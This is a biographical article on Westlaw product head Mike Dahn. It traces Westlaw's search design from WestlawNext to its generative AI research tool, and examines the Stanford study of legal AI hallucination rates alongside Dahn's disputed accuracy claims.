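# Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management at Thomson Reuters

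## Mike Dahn's work on Westlaw before generative AI, up to 2022

Mike Dahn is an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, and has led the service's product management since at least 2018. Law librarians have known of Dahn since the early 2010s, when Dahn spoke for WestlawNext, a rebuilt version of the service. AI researchers mostly learned of Dahn later. Dahn presented Westlaw's first generative AI feature, AI-Assisted Research, in 2023 and publicly defended it in 2024 after Stanford researchers reported high error rates. Introducing the 2024 LawNext podcast interview *Thomson Reuters' AI Strategy for Legal*, the journalist Bob Ambrogi counted Dahn among the executives most directly responsible for the company's work on generative AI.

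Westlaw is a subscription service for searching US primary law (cases, statutes and regulations) and secondary sources (the encyclopedias, treatises and guides that comment on it). A lawyer who relies on a case needs to know whether a later court has overruled it. KeyCite, a Westlaw tool since 1997, shows whether a case or statute is still good law and what has cited it. Westlaw also employs lawyers as editors to write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a case. The company files these under the West Key Number System, a classification of American law with more than 90,000 categories, according to Thomson Reuters' *Our AI timeline*. Software has helped with the filing since 2001. In a 2022 American Bar Association survey, 56.5% of respondents named Westlaw as the paid service they used most for legal research, according to Thomson Reuters' *Westlaw Precision Investor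 Webcast* (2022).

Dahn is a former law librarian, according to a March 2011 item in Legal Current, a Thomson Reuters blog. He was vice president of new product development in 2010, and the item gave his title as chief marketing and product development officer for Westlaw in the United States. By July 2011 he was a senior vice president in charge of marketing for WestlawNext, and by October his title also included "new initiative development". He was senior vice president for Westlaw product management when Westlaw Edge was announced in 2018, and head of product management for Westlaw by September 2022. Public sources give few other biographical details. The company's announcements don't mention a degree or when he joined, and a panel listing from the Minnesota state bar association gives only his title.

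The list of inventions in Trea's *Michael Dahn*, a page in a patent database, begins with an application published in October 2005. Thomson Reuters companies own most of the listed inventions and nearly all concern legal research, so the inventor is probably the same Dahn. The 2005 application addressed lawyers' habit of searching for cases and overlooking the encyclopedias and treatises that explain them, a habit Dahn was still discussing six years later. According to the abstract in RPX's *Systems, methods, interfaces and software for extending search results*, the system takes a query meant for court opinions and automatically runs it against a second database of other material too. It scores each candidate from the second database, drops those below a similarity threshold, and displays the rest separately beside the cases. This closely resembles ResultsPlus, a recommendation feature that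 Thomson Reuters dates to 2003.

### WestlawNext and its critics

Before 2010, a lawyer using Westlaw had to pick one of its many databases and then choose between a Boolean search, which joins exact terms with connectors such as "and" or "not", and a natural language search, which takes ordinary words. According to *Westlaw Next* (2010), a post on the law library blog Out of the Jungle, the lawyer then scanned and evaluated the results, followed links to related material, and repeated the process until they had found everything relevant or run out of time or money.

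Dahn had already designed a way to avoid the first of those choices. He is the only inventor named in *Graphical User Interfaces for Information Retrieval Systems* (Dahn, 2009), a patent application dating from December 31, 2007. In it, he observed that researchers miss useful information simply because they do not know where to search. His search page has a text box that grows with the query and a few boxes for narrowing the search. The server uses what the lawyer types there to select a database before it runs the query, so the lawyer never has to name one. The application also covers folders for saved documents and notes that a user can keep private or make public.

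In February 2010, Thomson Reuters launched WestlawNext, which had a single search box on its main page. Dahn was one of many people who worked on it. Plaintiff Magazine's *Westlaw's new upgrade* repeated reports from legal research blogs that 300 people had worked on the project full time since 2005, and the company's search patents from this period name several inventors. One of these patents, *Improved Systems, Methods, and Interfaces for Extending Legal Search Results*, by Conrad, Lu and colleagues, lists Dahn third of four inventors.

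His phrase for the purpose of the new system was "ending the tyranny of the keyword". Peter Jackson, then the company's chief scientist, explained what lay behind the slogan in Slaw's *On WestlawNext, State of the Art & Steve Jobs*, an interview with the legal blogger Jason Wilson. Under the old system, Jackson said, a lawyer had to guess which words a judge would have used. The new search engine, WestSearch, first tries to identify the legal issue behind a query and then looks for documents about that issue, whether or not they contain the lawyer's words. It draws on two kinds of information that the old engine had never used:

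- The first is the editors' work. Key Numbers and headnotes had previously helped people to navigate, but the search engine itself ignored them. In WestlawNext, as the outside reviewer in Adams Drafting's *Kicking the Tires of WestlawNext* explained, if the Key Number System groups two cases together and a search retrieves one, the engine takes the grouping into account in deciding whether to include the other.
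- The second is the behaviour of earlier customers: which documents they opened, printed, emailed or checked in KeyCite after similar searches. Because WestlawNext had no customers yet, the first data came from the older Westlaw.

Jackson explained the roles of the editors' classifications and customer behaviour in terms of recall, the share of all relevant documents that a search finds, and precision, the share of the documents found that are relevant. The classifications raise recall by letting in cases that lack the right words. That produces a very large set of results, and customer behaviour then restores precision by helping to decide which of them a lawyer sees.

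This use of customer behaviour drew the sharpest criticism. In February 2010, *The 21st Century Law Library Conundrum* (The Life of Books, 2010), a blog about law libraries, asked whether "crowd-sourcing the law" was good for the law or for researchers. The worry was presumably that an engine favouring documents other lawyers had opened would make well-known cases better known and rank lower the obscure case that would win an argument. A year later, Ronald Wheeler, a law librarian at the University of San Francisco, wrote in *Does WestlawNext Really Change Everything* (2011) that further study was needed before anyone could fully evaluate the system.

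Dahn replied in October 2011 in a two-part interview with Wilson. According to Legal Current's *WestlawNext*, which reported the first part, he first rejected the word "crowdsourcing". He said it means asking outsiders to do a job, and Thomson Reuters did not ask customers or the public to improve its algorithms. He then said that usage data was one feature of the algorithms and not their core, that Westlaw had richer usage data than most search engines, including Google, and that search engineers had long experience dealing with popularity.

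The point about the word is fair, but popularity can distort a ranking whether or not anyone volunteered for the task. His description of usage data as a mere feature addresses that concern more directly, but it fits poorly with Jackson's account, in which customer behaviour did much to narrow a huge set of results to a useful one. A signal can be a small part of the code and still decide which of two relevant cases reaches the first page. The appeal to the experience of search engineers in general is only partly reassuring, because web search has a different aim. Jackson said that lawyers, unlike most people searching the web, want to feel they have found everything relevant.

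Wilson's other question was whether WestlawNext's prices discouraged people from opening and skimming many documents. In the second part of the interview, as excerpted in Legal Current's *WestlawNext*, Dahn answered about the price of searching instead. In the older Westlaw, he said, each additional search cost more, so lawyers saved money by searching cases and statutes and skipping secondary sources. WestlawNext searched many kinds of content for one low price, and secondary sources' share of all usage had risen by 50% compared with the older service. Usage had therefore moved in the direction intended in the 2005 patent application. Dahn credited the pricing, but the new design also showed secondary sources to people who had not asked for them, and a change in the mix of documents people open is weak evidence of whether they open fewer.

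Law librarians as a group were more favorable to WestlawNext than the bloggers were, and the American Association of Law Libraries named it New Product of the Year for 2011.

### An email and a comparison of six services

On October 1, 2012, Dahn wrote in an email to Susan Nevelow Mart, the director of the law library at the University of Colorado, that "all of our algorithms are created by humans". Mart quoted this at the start of an article on how legal search engines differ. She attributed it to "a Westlaw engineer" in the text and named Dahn, by then a senior vice president, in a footnote. She argued that the people who build a search engine make choices its users cannot see, such as how close together the search words must be, which synonyms to add, and what to do with a case that contains four of five terms.

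Ambrogi reported in Above the Law, a legal news site, that the email partly spurred the study. Mart (2017), in *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact*, traced the experiment to a conference talk in January 2013, for which she had run one search, "right to receive information", in four services. Of the 40 cases in the four top-ten lists, 28 appeared in only one list.

Mart then expanded the test to fifty searches in six services: Westlaw, its main rival Lexis Advance, Fastcase, Google Scholar, Ravel and Casetext. Each search covered only the published decisions of one federal jurisdiction, so all six engines searched nearly the same documents. The searches were plain strings of words such as "job performance racial classification constitutional". Research assistants compared the top ten cases from each service for each search, 3,000 results in all, with a written statement of what the imaginary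 researcher wanted. They counted a case as relevant if it was likely to deserve a closer look.

| Service | Relevant, top ten results | Relevant, top five results |
|---|---|---|
| Westlaw | 67.0% | 77.6% |
| Lexis Advance | 57.0% | 64.4% |
| Fastcase | 44.7% | 49.2% |
| Google Scholar | 44.6% | 46.0% |
| Ravel | 40.5% | 43.8% |
| Casetext | 39.7% | 45.0% |

The services overlapped as little as the first search had suggested. On average, about 40% of the cases appeared in only one service, and just under 7% appeared in all six. Westlaw also had the highest share of relevant cases that no other service returned, at about a third of its results, compared with a fifth for Lexis Advance.

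Dahn's product, Westlaw, led an independent comparison by ten points. Mart thought its long investment in human classification and its large store of past searches might explain the lead, though she called any explanation speculation. But one in three of Westlaw's top ten cases was irrelevant even by a generous standard, and a lawyer who used only Westlaw would have missed relevant cases that other services ranked near the top.

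The percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest. Five assistants who judged the same searches agreed only moderately (0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). None of the searches used quotation marks, which favours engines that recognise legal phrases unaided. Mart also noted that two essential cases can be worth more to a lawyer than eight merely relevant ones, a difference her method could not measure. The engines also kept changing. When she repeated the 2013 search in Westlaw in 2016, three of the ten cases were new to the list, and only one of those had been decided since the first search.

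One footnote is relevant to the idea in Dahn's 2007 application that lawyers should not have to choose a database. For the test query "agency follows clear congressional intent", Westlaw returned 2,920 cases when the researcher selected a federal trial court database before searching, but four when the researcher searched from the main box and then narrowed the results. Lexis Advance returned the same number either way. A single query is little evidence of quality, and four cases may be better than thousands, but the researcher had no way of knowing that the order of these steps mattered. Mart asked the companies to disclose such design choices in general terms, and argued that they could do so without revealing trade secrets.

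### Westlaw Edge

Thomson Reuters launched the next version, Westlaw Edge, on July 12, 2018. Ambrogi (2018), who interviewed Dahn the day before, wrote that Dahn led the overall project and that a colleague, Jeff Arvidson, was responsible for its statistics on judges, courts and law firms. Dahn said the company had worked with hundreds of attorneys to study why research takes so long and how even experienced lawyers make mistakes. *Thomson Reuters Unveils New Legal Research Platform with Advanced AI*, the launch announcement carried by Legal IT Professionals, promoted the product as an advance in artificial intelligence, which in 2018 meant software that classifies and ranks existing text.

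KeyCite had always flagged a case when a later court expressly overruled it. But courts also undermine old cases without naming them. If a court overrules case A, then case B, which relied on A for the same point, may be bad law too, even though no court has said so. KeyCite Overruling Risk looks for cases like B. A classifier separates the cases that the overruling probably affects from those that are still safe, using the passages in which the cases cite one another and the headnotes of the overruled case. The lawyer then sees a warning and a link to the newer decision.

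The other, WestSearch Plus, uses headnotes to answer legal questions typed in ordinary English. The system sorts headnotes and customers' past questions by the kind of thing being asked, then finds and ranks headnotes that fit a new question. A lawyer could therefore get a poorly matched or outdated headnote, but its text came from Westlaw's existing collection and was attached to a real case. The generative tools that came five years later write new sentences, which introduces a new kind of error.

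Customers bought Edge quickly. Legal Current reported more than 1,500 purchases by legal organisations in the first 15 weeks. That figure comes from Thomson Reuters and does not separate new customers from existing ones who upgraded.

### Westlaw Precision and the test with 101 attorneys

Thomson Reuters (2022) announced that it had hired more than 250 additional attorney editors to mark up cases for Westlaw Precision, which launched on September 14, 2022. Dahn described this as the company's largest investment ever in editorial work. While the Key Number System classifies a case by its legal issues, the new editors also recorded how the court decided each issue, what kind of motion was before it, what the plaintiff was suing for, what sort of parties were involved and what had happened between them.

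The purpose was the one Dahn had named in 2010, to stop lawyers from having to guess which words an opinion uses. If a lawyer needs contract cases about a failure to deliver goods, a search for "failure to deliver" may miss both an opinion about a party that refused to deliver magnesium alloy and one about capacitors that never arrived. An editor who reads both opinions gives them the same tag, which the lawyer can select. Tags also keep out cases that use the right words in the wrong context, such as a mention of "poor performance" unrelated to the issue.

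At a press briefing covered in ABA Journal's *Thomson Reuters releases new version of online legal research platform Westlaw*, Dahn called the tagging an "enormous undertaking" that was going topic by topic. At launch it covered published cases from the previous 12 years, plus older landmark cases, in eight areas including employment, securities and antitrust. The company planned to add 15 more topics in 2022 and 2023. Dahn promised existing customers an upgrade at a "reasonable premium", but a spokesman declined to give the price.

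The most prominent claim was about speed. According to the launch announcement, the company tested the product with more than 100 practising lawyers, and users of the new tool found relevant cases in less than half the time needed by "those using traditional search methods", and found almost twice as many. According to slides from the investor webcast that November, where Dahn presented the product in detail, all 101 attorneys used Westlaw Edge first and Westlaw Precision second, with different research questions for each, over an hour and a half of research. The announcement's wording suggests instead that two separate groups each used one product.

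That weakens the claim considerably. The attorneys had already done one round of the exercise before they opened Precision, and that practice alone may have made them quicker. The second questions may also have been easier or had more relevant cases to find. Tiredness, however, could have hidden part of Precision's advantage. The usual remedy is to start half of the participants on each product and swap the questions between products, so that order and difficulty affect both products equally. The slides contain no mention of this remedy or of who judged which cases were relevant.

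They also report that after ten minutes, users of Precision had found three times as many relevant cases. Good tags should produce an early lead, since the filters bring up on-point cases at once, but so should a warm-up round. Precision very probably saves time on the topics its editors have tagged. It is clear how the tags would do this, and Mart's best guess was that human classification also explained Westlaw's lead in her comparison. The test cannot show how much time Precision saves, and it gives no reason to expect a saving in areas of law that the editors had not yet reached.

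The webcast, held two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, also promoted the tags as useful data for AI, not just as filters for lawyers. One slide compared two summaries of the same decision about an injured cruise passenger. A competitor's gave only the rule, that maritime law does not allow damages for loss of consortium, the harm an injury does to a marriage. Westlaw's added who was suing, how the accident had happened and what exceptions might apply. According to the next slide, AI has more trouble finding the right patterns or telling similar situations apart when its data is less detailed. Dahn had made the same argument in the September announcement, where he called the new markup the foundation for "a new wave of innovation".

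## Bringing generative AI into Westlaw, 2023 to mid-2024

About six months after the investor webcast, Thomson Reuters began showing customers what a large language model (LLM) could do with Westlaw's content. An LLM writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in an enormous body of writing. In June 2023 the company promised in Legal Current's *Generative AI Product Preview* that lawyers would soon be able to chat with Westlaw as they would with a colleague and get answers to complex questions "in seconds".

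Dahn demonstrated the feature, then called Ask Westlaw, in a webinar on June 13. According to Legal Current's *Generative AI in Action*, he said it could answer general research questions as well as questions about specific documents. He acknowledged customers' concerns about accuracy and said the company was doing "a lot of pre-processing and post-processing" to verify results. Joel Hron, then a vice president of technology, explained the method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds relevant documents and then has an LLM write an answer from them.

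On June 26, 2023, Thomson Reuters announced an agreement to buy Casetext for $650 million in cash (Thomson Reuters, 2023). Casetext, one of the services in Mart's comparison, had early access to OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Its 104 employees had used the model to build CoCounsel, an AI assistant that reviews documents, writes research memos and helps lawyers prepare for depositions. The sale closed on August 17 (Thomson Reuters, 2023).

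It is hard to tell how much Casetext contributed to the new Westlaw feature. Dahn had demonstrated Ask Westlaw before Thomson Reuters announced its purchase of Casetext, so the project did not begin with Casetext. In a statement in LawSites' *Thomson Reuters Teases Generative AI Updates to Westlaw Precision Coming Nov. 15* (2023), the company said Casetext had helped it bring the product to market sooner. In its launch announcement, Thomson Reuters (2023) credited "innovation in Casetext" but did not specify what that innovation was.

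### The November 2023 launch

On November 14 the company briefed more than 20 legal journalists, eight in person in New York. The next day it released AI-Assisted Research to US customers of Westlaw Precision, the version with editor-tagged cases, at no extra cost. According to Thomson Reuters' *Westlaw Precision Launch Media Round-Up* (2023), chief product officer David Wong opened the event, and Dahn gave the long presentation on AI-Assisted Research. Emily Colbert presented plans for Practical Law, a collection of how-to guides and templates that would get its own AI tool in January. Jake Heller, Casetext's cofounder, presented CoCounsel.

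Dahn was responsible for Westlaw but not for everything the company sold as generative AI. Thomson Reuters' launch webcast page, *Generative AI*, lists his territory as Westlaw in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Colbert led Practical Law, Heller led CoCounsel, and by early 2024 Hron was head of artificial intelligence and of Thomson Reuters Labs. OpenAI supplied the language model.

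At the briefing Dahn called the launch "the biggest transformational change in legal research" since lawyers moved from books to online services. He also said, more cautiously, "Hallucination-free is a relatively low bar, but accuracy is more important," according to LawSites' *Major Thomson Reuters News* (2023). By hallucination he meant an invention, such as a case that does not exist. An answer can cite only real cases and still get the law wrong. In Above the Law's *Westlaw AI Launch Forces Confrontation With The Inner Workings* (2023), Joe Patrice described material that could lead such a system to make mistakes, such as a dissent, a judge's passing remark that does not decide the case, or a statute that a newer one has replaced.

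The distinction is sound, and it was also useful against LexisNexis, which had launched its own tool, Lexis+ AI, three weeks earlier with a promise of "hallucination-free" results. Thomson Reuters's media summary presents Dahn's remark as a response to that.

But Dahn's department did not use the word "hallucination" consistently. In Thomson Reuters' *Introducing AI-Assisted Research*, Erik Lindberg, a senior director of Westlaw product management, described hallucinations as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false", and said "we avoid that" through trusted content and checks. That description covers a confident misstatement of a real case, so Lindberg was promising considerably more than Dahn.

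### How AI-Assisted Research answers a question

Suppose a lawyer asks whether, in the Sixth Circuit, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. The Sixth Circuit is the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, and the question comes from the test set in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), the Stanford study of legal AI tools. From the company's descriptions and the launch coverage, the process runs roughly as follows:

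1. The lawyer selects a jurisdiction and types the question in ordinary English. At launch the tool could search only one or two jurisdictions at a time.
2. Westlaw's search engine looks for relevant primary law, with help from headnotes, Key Numbers and KeyCite. Here it should find the Act itself and Sixth Circuit decisions on what employers must do.
3. The system sends this material to GPT-4 together with the question, and tells the model to answer from the documents.
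4. The model writes an answer in prose. Footnotes link its statements to the sources, and the lawyer can hover over a footnote to read an excerpt or click to open the case.
5. A longer list of sources appears below the answer for further reading. At launch it held only primary law, and Thomson Reuters later added secondary sources.

RAG is like an open-book exam because the LLM can use the text of a decision when it answers. Without that text, it has to rely on what it retained from training, which may be very little for an obscure case and nothing for a decision issued last week.

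Each step can still go wrong. The search might return a decision from another circuit that discusses commuting in almost the same words, or an older Sixth Circuit decision that a later one has overruled. Similar wording is a poor guide to whether a case governs, because that also depends on the court, the date and any special conditions. In the Stanford tests, AI-Assisted Research presented a Ninth Circuit panel's ruling on interest from lawyers' client accounts as current law, although the full court had overruled it. An outsider can't tell whether the search missed the later decision or the model failed to use it.

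Even when the search found the right case, the model could misread it, for example by reporting the employer's argument as the court's ruling. AI-Assisted Research made this mistake with *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a dispute over property in the online game Second Life, when it attributed the defendant's announced policy on players' intellectual property to the court. It also gave the researchers the opposite of the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*, answering that a lender that receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the loan money.

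Finally, the answer may be correct but cite a source that doesn't support it, an error the Stanford researchers call misgrounding. A correct statement about commuting might cite a case that concerns only wheelchair access inside an office. The researchers' own example is a correct statement that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage, with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, the case on police warnings.

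The researchers repeatedly saw AI-Assisted Research state a rule from an overruled case without citing it. They suspected that the system adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out any case that KeyCite marks as bad law. If they were right, this safeguard against citing bad law removed the reader's best clue that the stated rule was wrong.

### Testing, and the decision to release

Dahn wrote in a 2024 guest post for Legal Current that the company tested the tool with hundreds of real-world research questions before and after its release. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a third, more senior lawyer settled any disagreement.

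This procedure is sensible because a second lawyer catches some of the first one's grading mistakes, and real questions are a better guide to ordinary use than invented ones. But outsiders can't check the result, because Dahn did not publish the questions, the grading rules or the rate at which the two lawyers disagreed. He also did not say whether a correct answer with a bad footnote counted as an error. The disagreement rate matters because lawyers can differ a good deal over such judgments, as Mart's assistants did over which cases were relevant. These gaps also affect the accuracy figure of about 90% that Dahn later drew from the tests.

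The company also tested the tool with customers, after explaining that it should speed up their research and not replace it. Their feedback was "extraordinarily positive even when they found inaccuracies themselves", Dahn wrote. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) recalled that the company, knowing the answers would sometimes contain errors, asked attorneys whether it should release the tool now or wait until it was perfect. Most said they wanted it now, because they would never trust an answer they knew AI had written and would find any error when they read the primary law. According to Dahn, that is why the product has "AI" in its name. The change from Ask Westlaw to AI-Assisted Research fits this explanation.

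The question made the answer rather easy, though, because Dahn expected error-free answers to be a long way off, so "wait until it was perfect" meant waiting for years. A choice between releasing at the current error rate and waiting six months for a lower one would have been more informative. The attorneys were also predicting their own behaviour, and someone who has just been thinking about AI errors may promise to check every source but check fewer after fifty good answers in a row.

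From the first day, the tool's home page carried a warning that it "can occasionally produce inaccuracies" and that lawyers should always combine it with additional research. Jean O'Grady, a law librarian who attended the briefing, wanted a more prominent warning. In Legal Tech Monitor's *Thomson Reuters Launches Generative AI Powered Solutions for Research and Workflow* (2023), she suggested a red border around the text or an opening screen that users would have to acknowledge.

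The company also listed kinds of questions that the tool did not support, including comparisons across many states, filing deadlines, predictions of how a court would rule and questions about a particular case. In June, Dahn had said Ask Westlaw could handle questions about a particular case. The tool had also become slower. An answer took between 90 seconds and three minutes, according to LawSites, and users could ask for an email when it was ready. O'Grady asked Dahn whether lawyers had complained about the wait. He said they had not, because the tool saved them time overall.

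### The LawNext podcast

Ambrogi interviewed Dahn and Hron together for LawNext in early 2024. As reported in Legal Current's *Podcast Highlights*, their topics roughly matched their jobs, and Hron discussed how software gets built. He said that before LLMs, only specialist engineers and scientists could work with AI models, but now anyone who can type a sentence can try out an idea, which let more of the company's staff help develop products. He also credited CoCounsel with a distinctive approach to building an assistant and adding skills to it quickly.

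Dahn returned to a problem he had been raising since WestlawNext, that courts describe the same law and facts in many different words. He thought LLMs could help because they handle variations in language much better than earlier software. The phrase he heard most from customers was "game changer", and one corporate lawyer told him that outside counsel would have charged $2,500 for the answer the tool had just given. But he repeated that the tool should "dramatically accelerate thorough research" rather than replace it, and he did not expect AI to cause massive layoffs at law firms.

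He also argued that Thomson Reuters could do "substantially better" with AI than other companies because its editors' headnotes and classifications help bring the right material to the model. That is plausible for retrieval, where Westlaw already led in Mart's study. The argument is weaker for the writing step, since good headnotes help a search engine find a case but don't guarantee that the model will read it correctly.

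Dahn's best-known remark on the podcast came in his explanation of RAG. The Stanford researchers quoted a few words of it, and LawSites later published the full passage. Dahn said that when the company gave legal questions to GPT-4, ChatGPT and other models on their own, they made up cases, statutes, citations and "elements of a cause of action", the things a plaintiff has to prove. With RAG, the company gives the model the right cases, statutes and regulations and tells it to look there for the answer. "So that dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero," he said. As a result, he said, the company did not often see "a made-up case name or a made-up statute".

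In context, the claim is mostly about invented sources. It is consistent with Dahn's statement in November that a tool could avoid inventing sources and still give wrong answers. Ambrogi pointed out that Dahn was speaking of AI-Assisted Research, not the company's other AI tools.

The context only partly excuses the remark. An invented element of a cause of action is a false statement of law, and it can appear in an answer whose citations are all real. Dahn had just listed this kind of error among the hallucinations of models working alone, so a listener could reasonably have thought that "nearly zero" covered it too. He also gave no count in the passage. AI-Assisted Research later gave the Stanford researchers a description of a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules, which is close to the made-up statute Dahn had in mind. This one example shows that RAG had not eliminated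 such inventions, though it doesn't show that they were common.

### Claims Explorer

On July 21, 2024, Thomson Reuters introduced Claims Explorer, which helps lawyers identify claims a client could bring (Thomson Reuters, 2024). According to Thomson Reuters' help page *Claims explorer*, the lawyer chooses a state, adds federal law if it is relevant, and enters the facts. The tool then lists possible claims or counterclaims under statutes, the common law and the Constitution. It also explains why each might apply, according to Thomson Reuters' *Westlaw Precision with CoCounsel Overview Brochure* (2026).

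Dahn said that customers had complained for years about claims research, which can take hours, and that even experienced lawyers miss claims. As evidence, he cited how often reputable firms try to add claims after their first filings. Courts do not always allow this, and a missed claim can cost a client damages or attorney's fees. In a company survey, he said, 23% of attorneys reported turning away business because they saw no valid claim, then later learning that one existed.

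The company first tried to solve the problem with AI alone, and Dahn said "it didn't work very well". Its attorney editors then wrote new material about causes of action for the AI to use, which made it work much better. He said the company would do the same for other tasks where AI alone struggled. This example supports his case for editors better than a general appeal to Westlaw's 150 years of editorial work, because the company had tried the task without the new material. However, it published no figures for either version.

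Thomson Reuters did publish figures for the finished tool, reporting that attorneys who used Claims Explorer found relevant causes of action three times faster than with traditional methods. The company also reviewed lawsuits in which firms from the Am Law 50, a list of the largest US law firms, had added claims after their first filings, and the tool found 94% of the added claims. That figure measures recall, and a tool that listed every conceivable claim would score 100% but be of little use. The announcement gives no figure for precision. It also doesn't make clear whether the testers entered the facts from the first filing or from the amended one, where the lawyers may already have rewritten them to fit the new claim.

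## The Stanford study of legal AI and Dahn's reply, 2024

On May 23, 2024, two months before the launch of Claims Explorer, researchers from Stanford and Yale released *Hallucination-Free?*, the first preregistered test of commercial AI tools for legal research, along with a summary, Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*. The first version compared Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters with GPT-4 on its own. Both legal tools hallucinated on more than 17% of the questions. Law360, a news service that LexisNexis owns, reported in *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* that Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Ask Practical Law AI answered 19% accurately.

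The researchers twice quoted Dahn's "nearly zero" remark from the podcast and disputed it. In LawSites, Ambrogi objected that they never acknowledged the remark was about AI-Assisted Research, which they had not tested.

Thomson Reuters had a similar complaint about the whole comparison. Ask Practical Law AI draws only on how-to guides and similar material, and the company said that researching primary law was "not its intended use". Greg Lambert, who runs knowledge services at the law firm Jackson Walker, gave AI-Assisted Research a question that the researchers had used as an example of failure: why did Justice Ginsburg dissent in *Obergefell*, the same-sex marriage case? Ginsburg did not dissent. Ask Practical Law AI had accepted the mistake, but AI-Assisted Research corrected it. (The question did not affect the scores, because the researchers had tried it before they settled on their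 test set.)

The researchers replied that they had asked for AI-Assisted Research three times and Thomson Reuters had refused each time. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor and co-author of the paper, told Ambrogi that this "illustrates a core point of the study", the lack of transparency in legal AI. The researchers also pointed out in the paper that Thomson Reuters marketed Practical Law as a source of accurate answers "across all major practice areas".

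Ambrogi and Thomson Reuters were right about the tool. Lexis+ AI could search cases and statutes while Ask Practical Law AI could not, so the first version was a poor comparison of the two companies. But Thomson Reuters had kept the researchers from making a better comparison by not giving them access to AI-Assisted Research until after the first version came out. They ran their questions on it between May 23 and 27. The updated version, released on May 30, also says that Dahn's remark was about AI-Assisted Research.

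The *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published the study in 2025, and its authors thanked Dahn, among others, for comments. The study's figures describe the products as they were in spring 2024.

### Questions and grading

The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly on March 22, 2024. This kept them from choosing questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. They later reworded a few, but leaving those out lowers the hallucination rate of AI-Assisted Research only from 33% to 31%. The questions fall into four groups:

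- General legal research (80 questions) covers bar exam problems, legal rules and doctrines, and how one Supreme Court decision treated an earlier one. One question is "What are the four fair use factors?"
- Questions specific to a jurisdiction or time (70) concern disagreements between federal appeals courts, recent changes in the law, issues the Supreme Court has decided and the local rules of federal trial courts.
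- False-premise questions (22) contain a mistake. One asks for a case holding that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels.
- Factual recall questions (30) ask for a case's year, citation or author.

People with legal training graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as incorrect if it contained any false statement, "whether material to the response or not". A true answer that left out part of what the question asked still counted as correct.

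The graders then checked the citations in correct answers. They marked an answer misgrounded if a citation did not support the statement, and ungrounded if a key statement had no citation. The researchers combined these labels into three results: accurate (correct and properly cited), hallucinated (incorrect or misgrounded) and incomplete (ungrounded, irrelevant or a refusal).

One of three graders marked each answer. A fourth, who could not see the first grades, marked a sample of 48 and agreed on the final result 85% of the time.

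### Results

The percentages below come from the counts in the appendix of *Hallucination-Free?*. The last column leaves out incomplete answers, so it shows how often a tool was wrong when it gave a full answer.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
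| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4 alone | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

AI-Assisted Research was accurate about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it hallucinated about twice as often, because it gave a full answer to many more questions. When they gave full answers, the two Thomson Reuters tools were wrong about equally often, and nearly as often as GPT-4. GPT-4 was accurate on more questions than AI-Assisted Research, though that comparison somewhat favors GPT-4, since the researchers had told it not to hedge and to cite cases.

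AI-Assisted Research may have done worse than Lexis+ AI partly because its answers were longer, averaging 350 words against 219, which left more room for false statements. The researchers also compared each tool's answers with the documents it had retrieved to judge what caused the hallucinations. Errors of reasoning, such as misreading a case, contributed to 61% of the hallucinations in AI-Assisted Research and 28% of those in Lexis+ AI. Poor retrieval contributed to 20% and 47%, respectively.

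That works out to about 40 answers with reasoning errors for Westlaw's tool and 10 for its rival, and 13 with retrieval failures against 16. Westlaw's search therefore did at least as well as its competitor's. Most of the extra errors came when the model used what the search had found, which is the step where Westlaw's editors can help least. But the researchers could not see which passages each model had received, so their diagnoses are partly guesswork.

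The results for AI-Assisted Research also varied with the type of question:

| Question type | Questions | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | 36 (45%) | 17 (21%) | 27 (34%) |
| Jurisdiction or time | 70 | 31 (44%) | 10 (14%) | 29 (41%) |
| False premise | 22 | 16 (73%) | 1 (5%) | 5 (23%) |
| Factual recall | 30 | 2 (7%) | 23 (77%) | 5 (17%) |

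### Dahn's reply

Dahn answered the updated study in a guest post on Legal Current, which was out by June 10. He thanked the researchers and said he agreed with the spirit of their work, but was "quite surprised" by the result. He wrote that the company's own tests showed an accuracy rate of "approximately 90% based on how our customers use it". He suggested that the results differed partly because the study included types of question that "we very rarely or never see". He added that the company had warned users about errors, that users could usually spot them quickly, and that Thomson Reuters wanted to help build shared benchmarks.

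LexisNexis also disputed its results and said its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate. But the gap between the study's figures and the company's own was widest for Westlaw. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) called Dahn's post "something of a defiant response" and noted that Thomson Reuters could hardly sell lawyers a product that was 42% accurate.

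The company had warned users from the start, as Dahn said, but its notice told them that errors happened "occasionally". That word fairly describes an error in one answer out of ten, but not one out of three, so whether the warning was adequate depends on whose error rate is closer to what customers saw.

He also conceded that products like this one "could be more explicit about specific limitations". Legaltech News, in a report excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *Updated Stanford Report Finds High Hallucination Rates On Westlaw AI*, took this to be about trick questions. But AI-Assisted Research did better on false-premise questions than on any other kind, and without them its accuracy would fall to 38%. The concession makes more sense for factual recall, where the tool rarely gave a full answer. A lawyer who knew that the tool couldn't reliably identify who wrote an opinion would look that up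 in the case itself.

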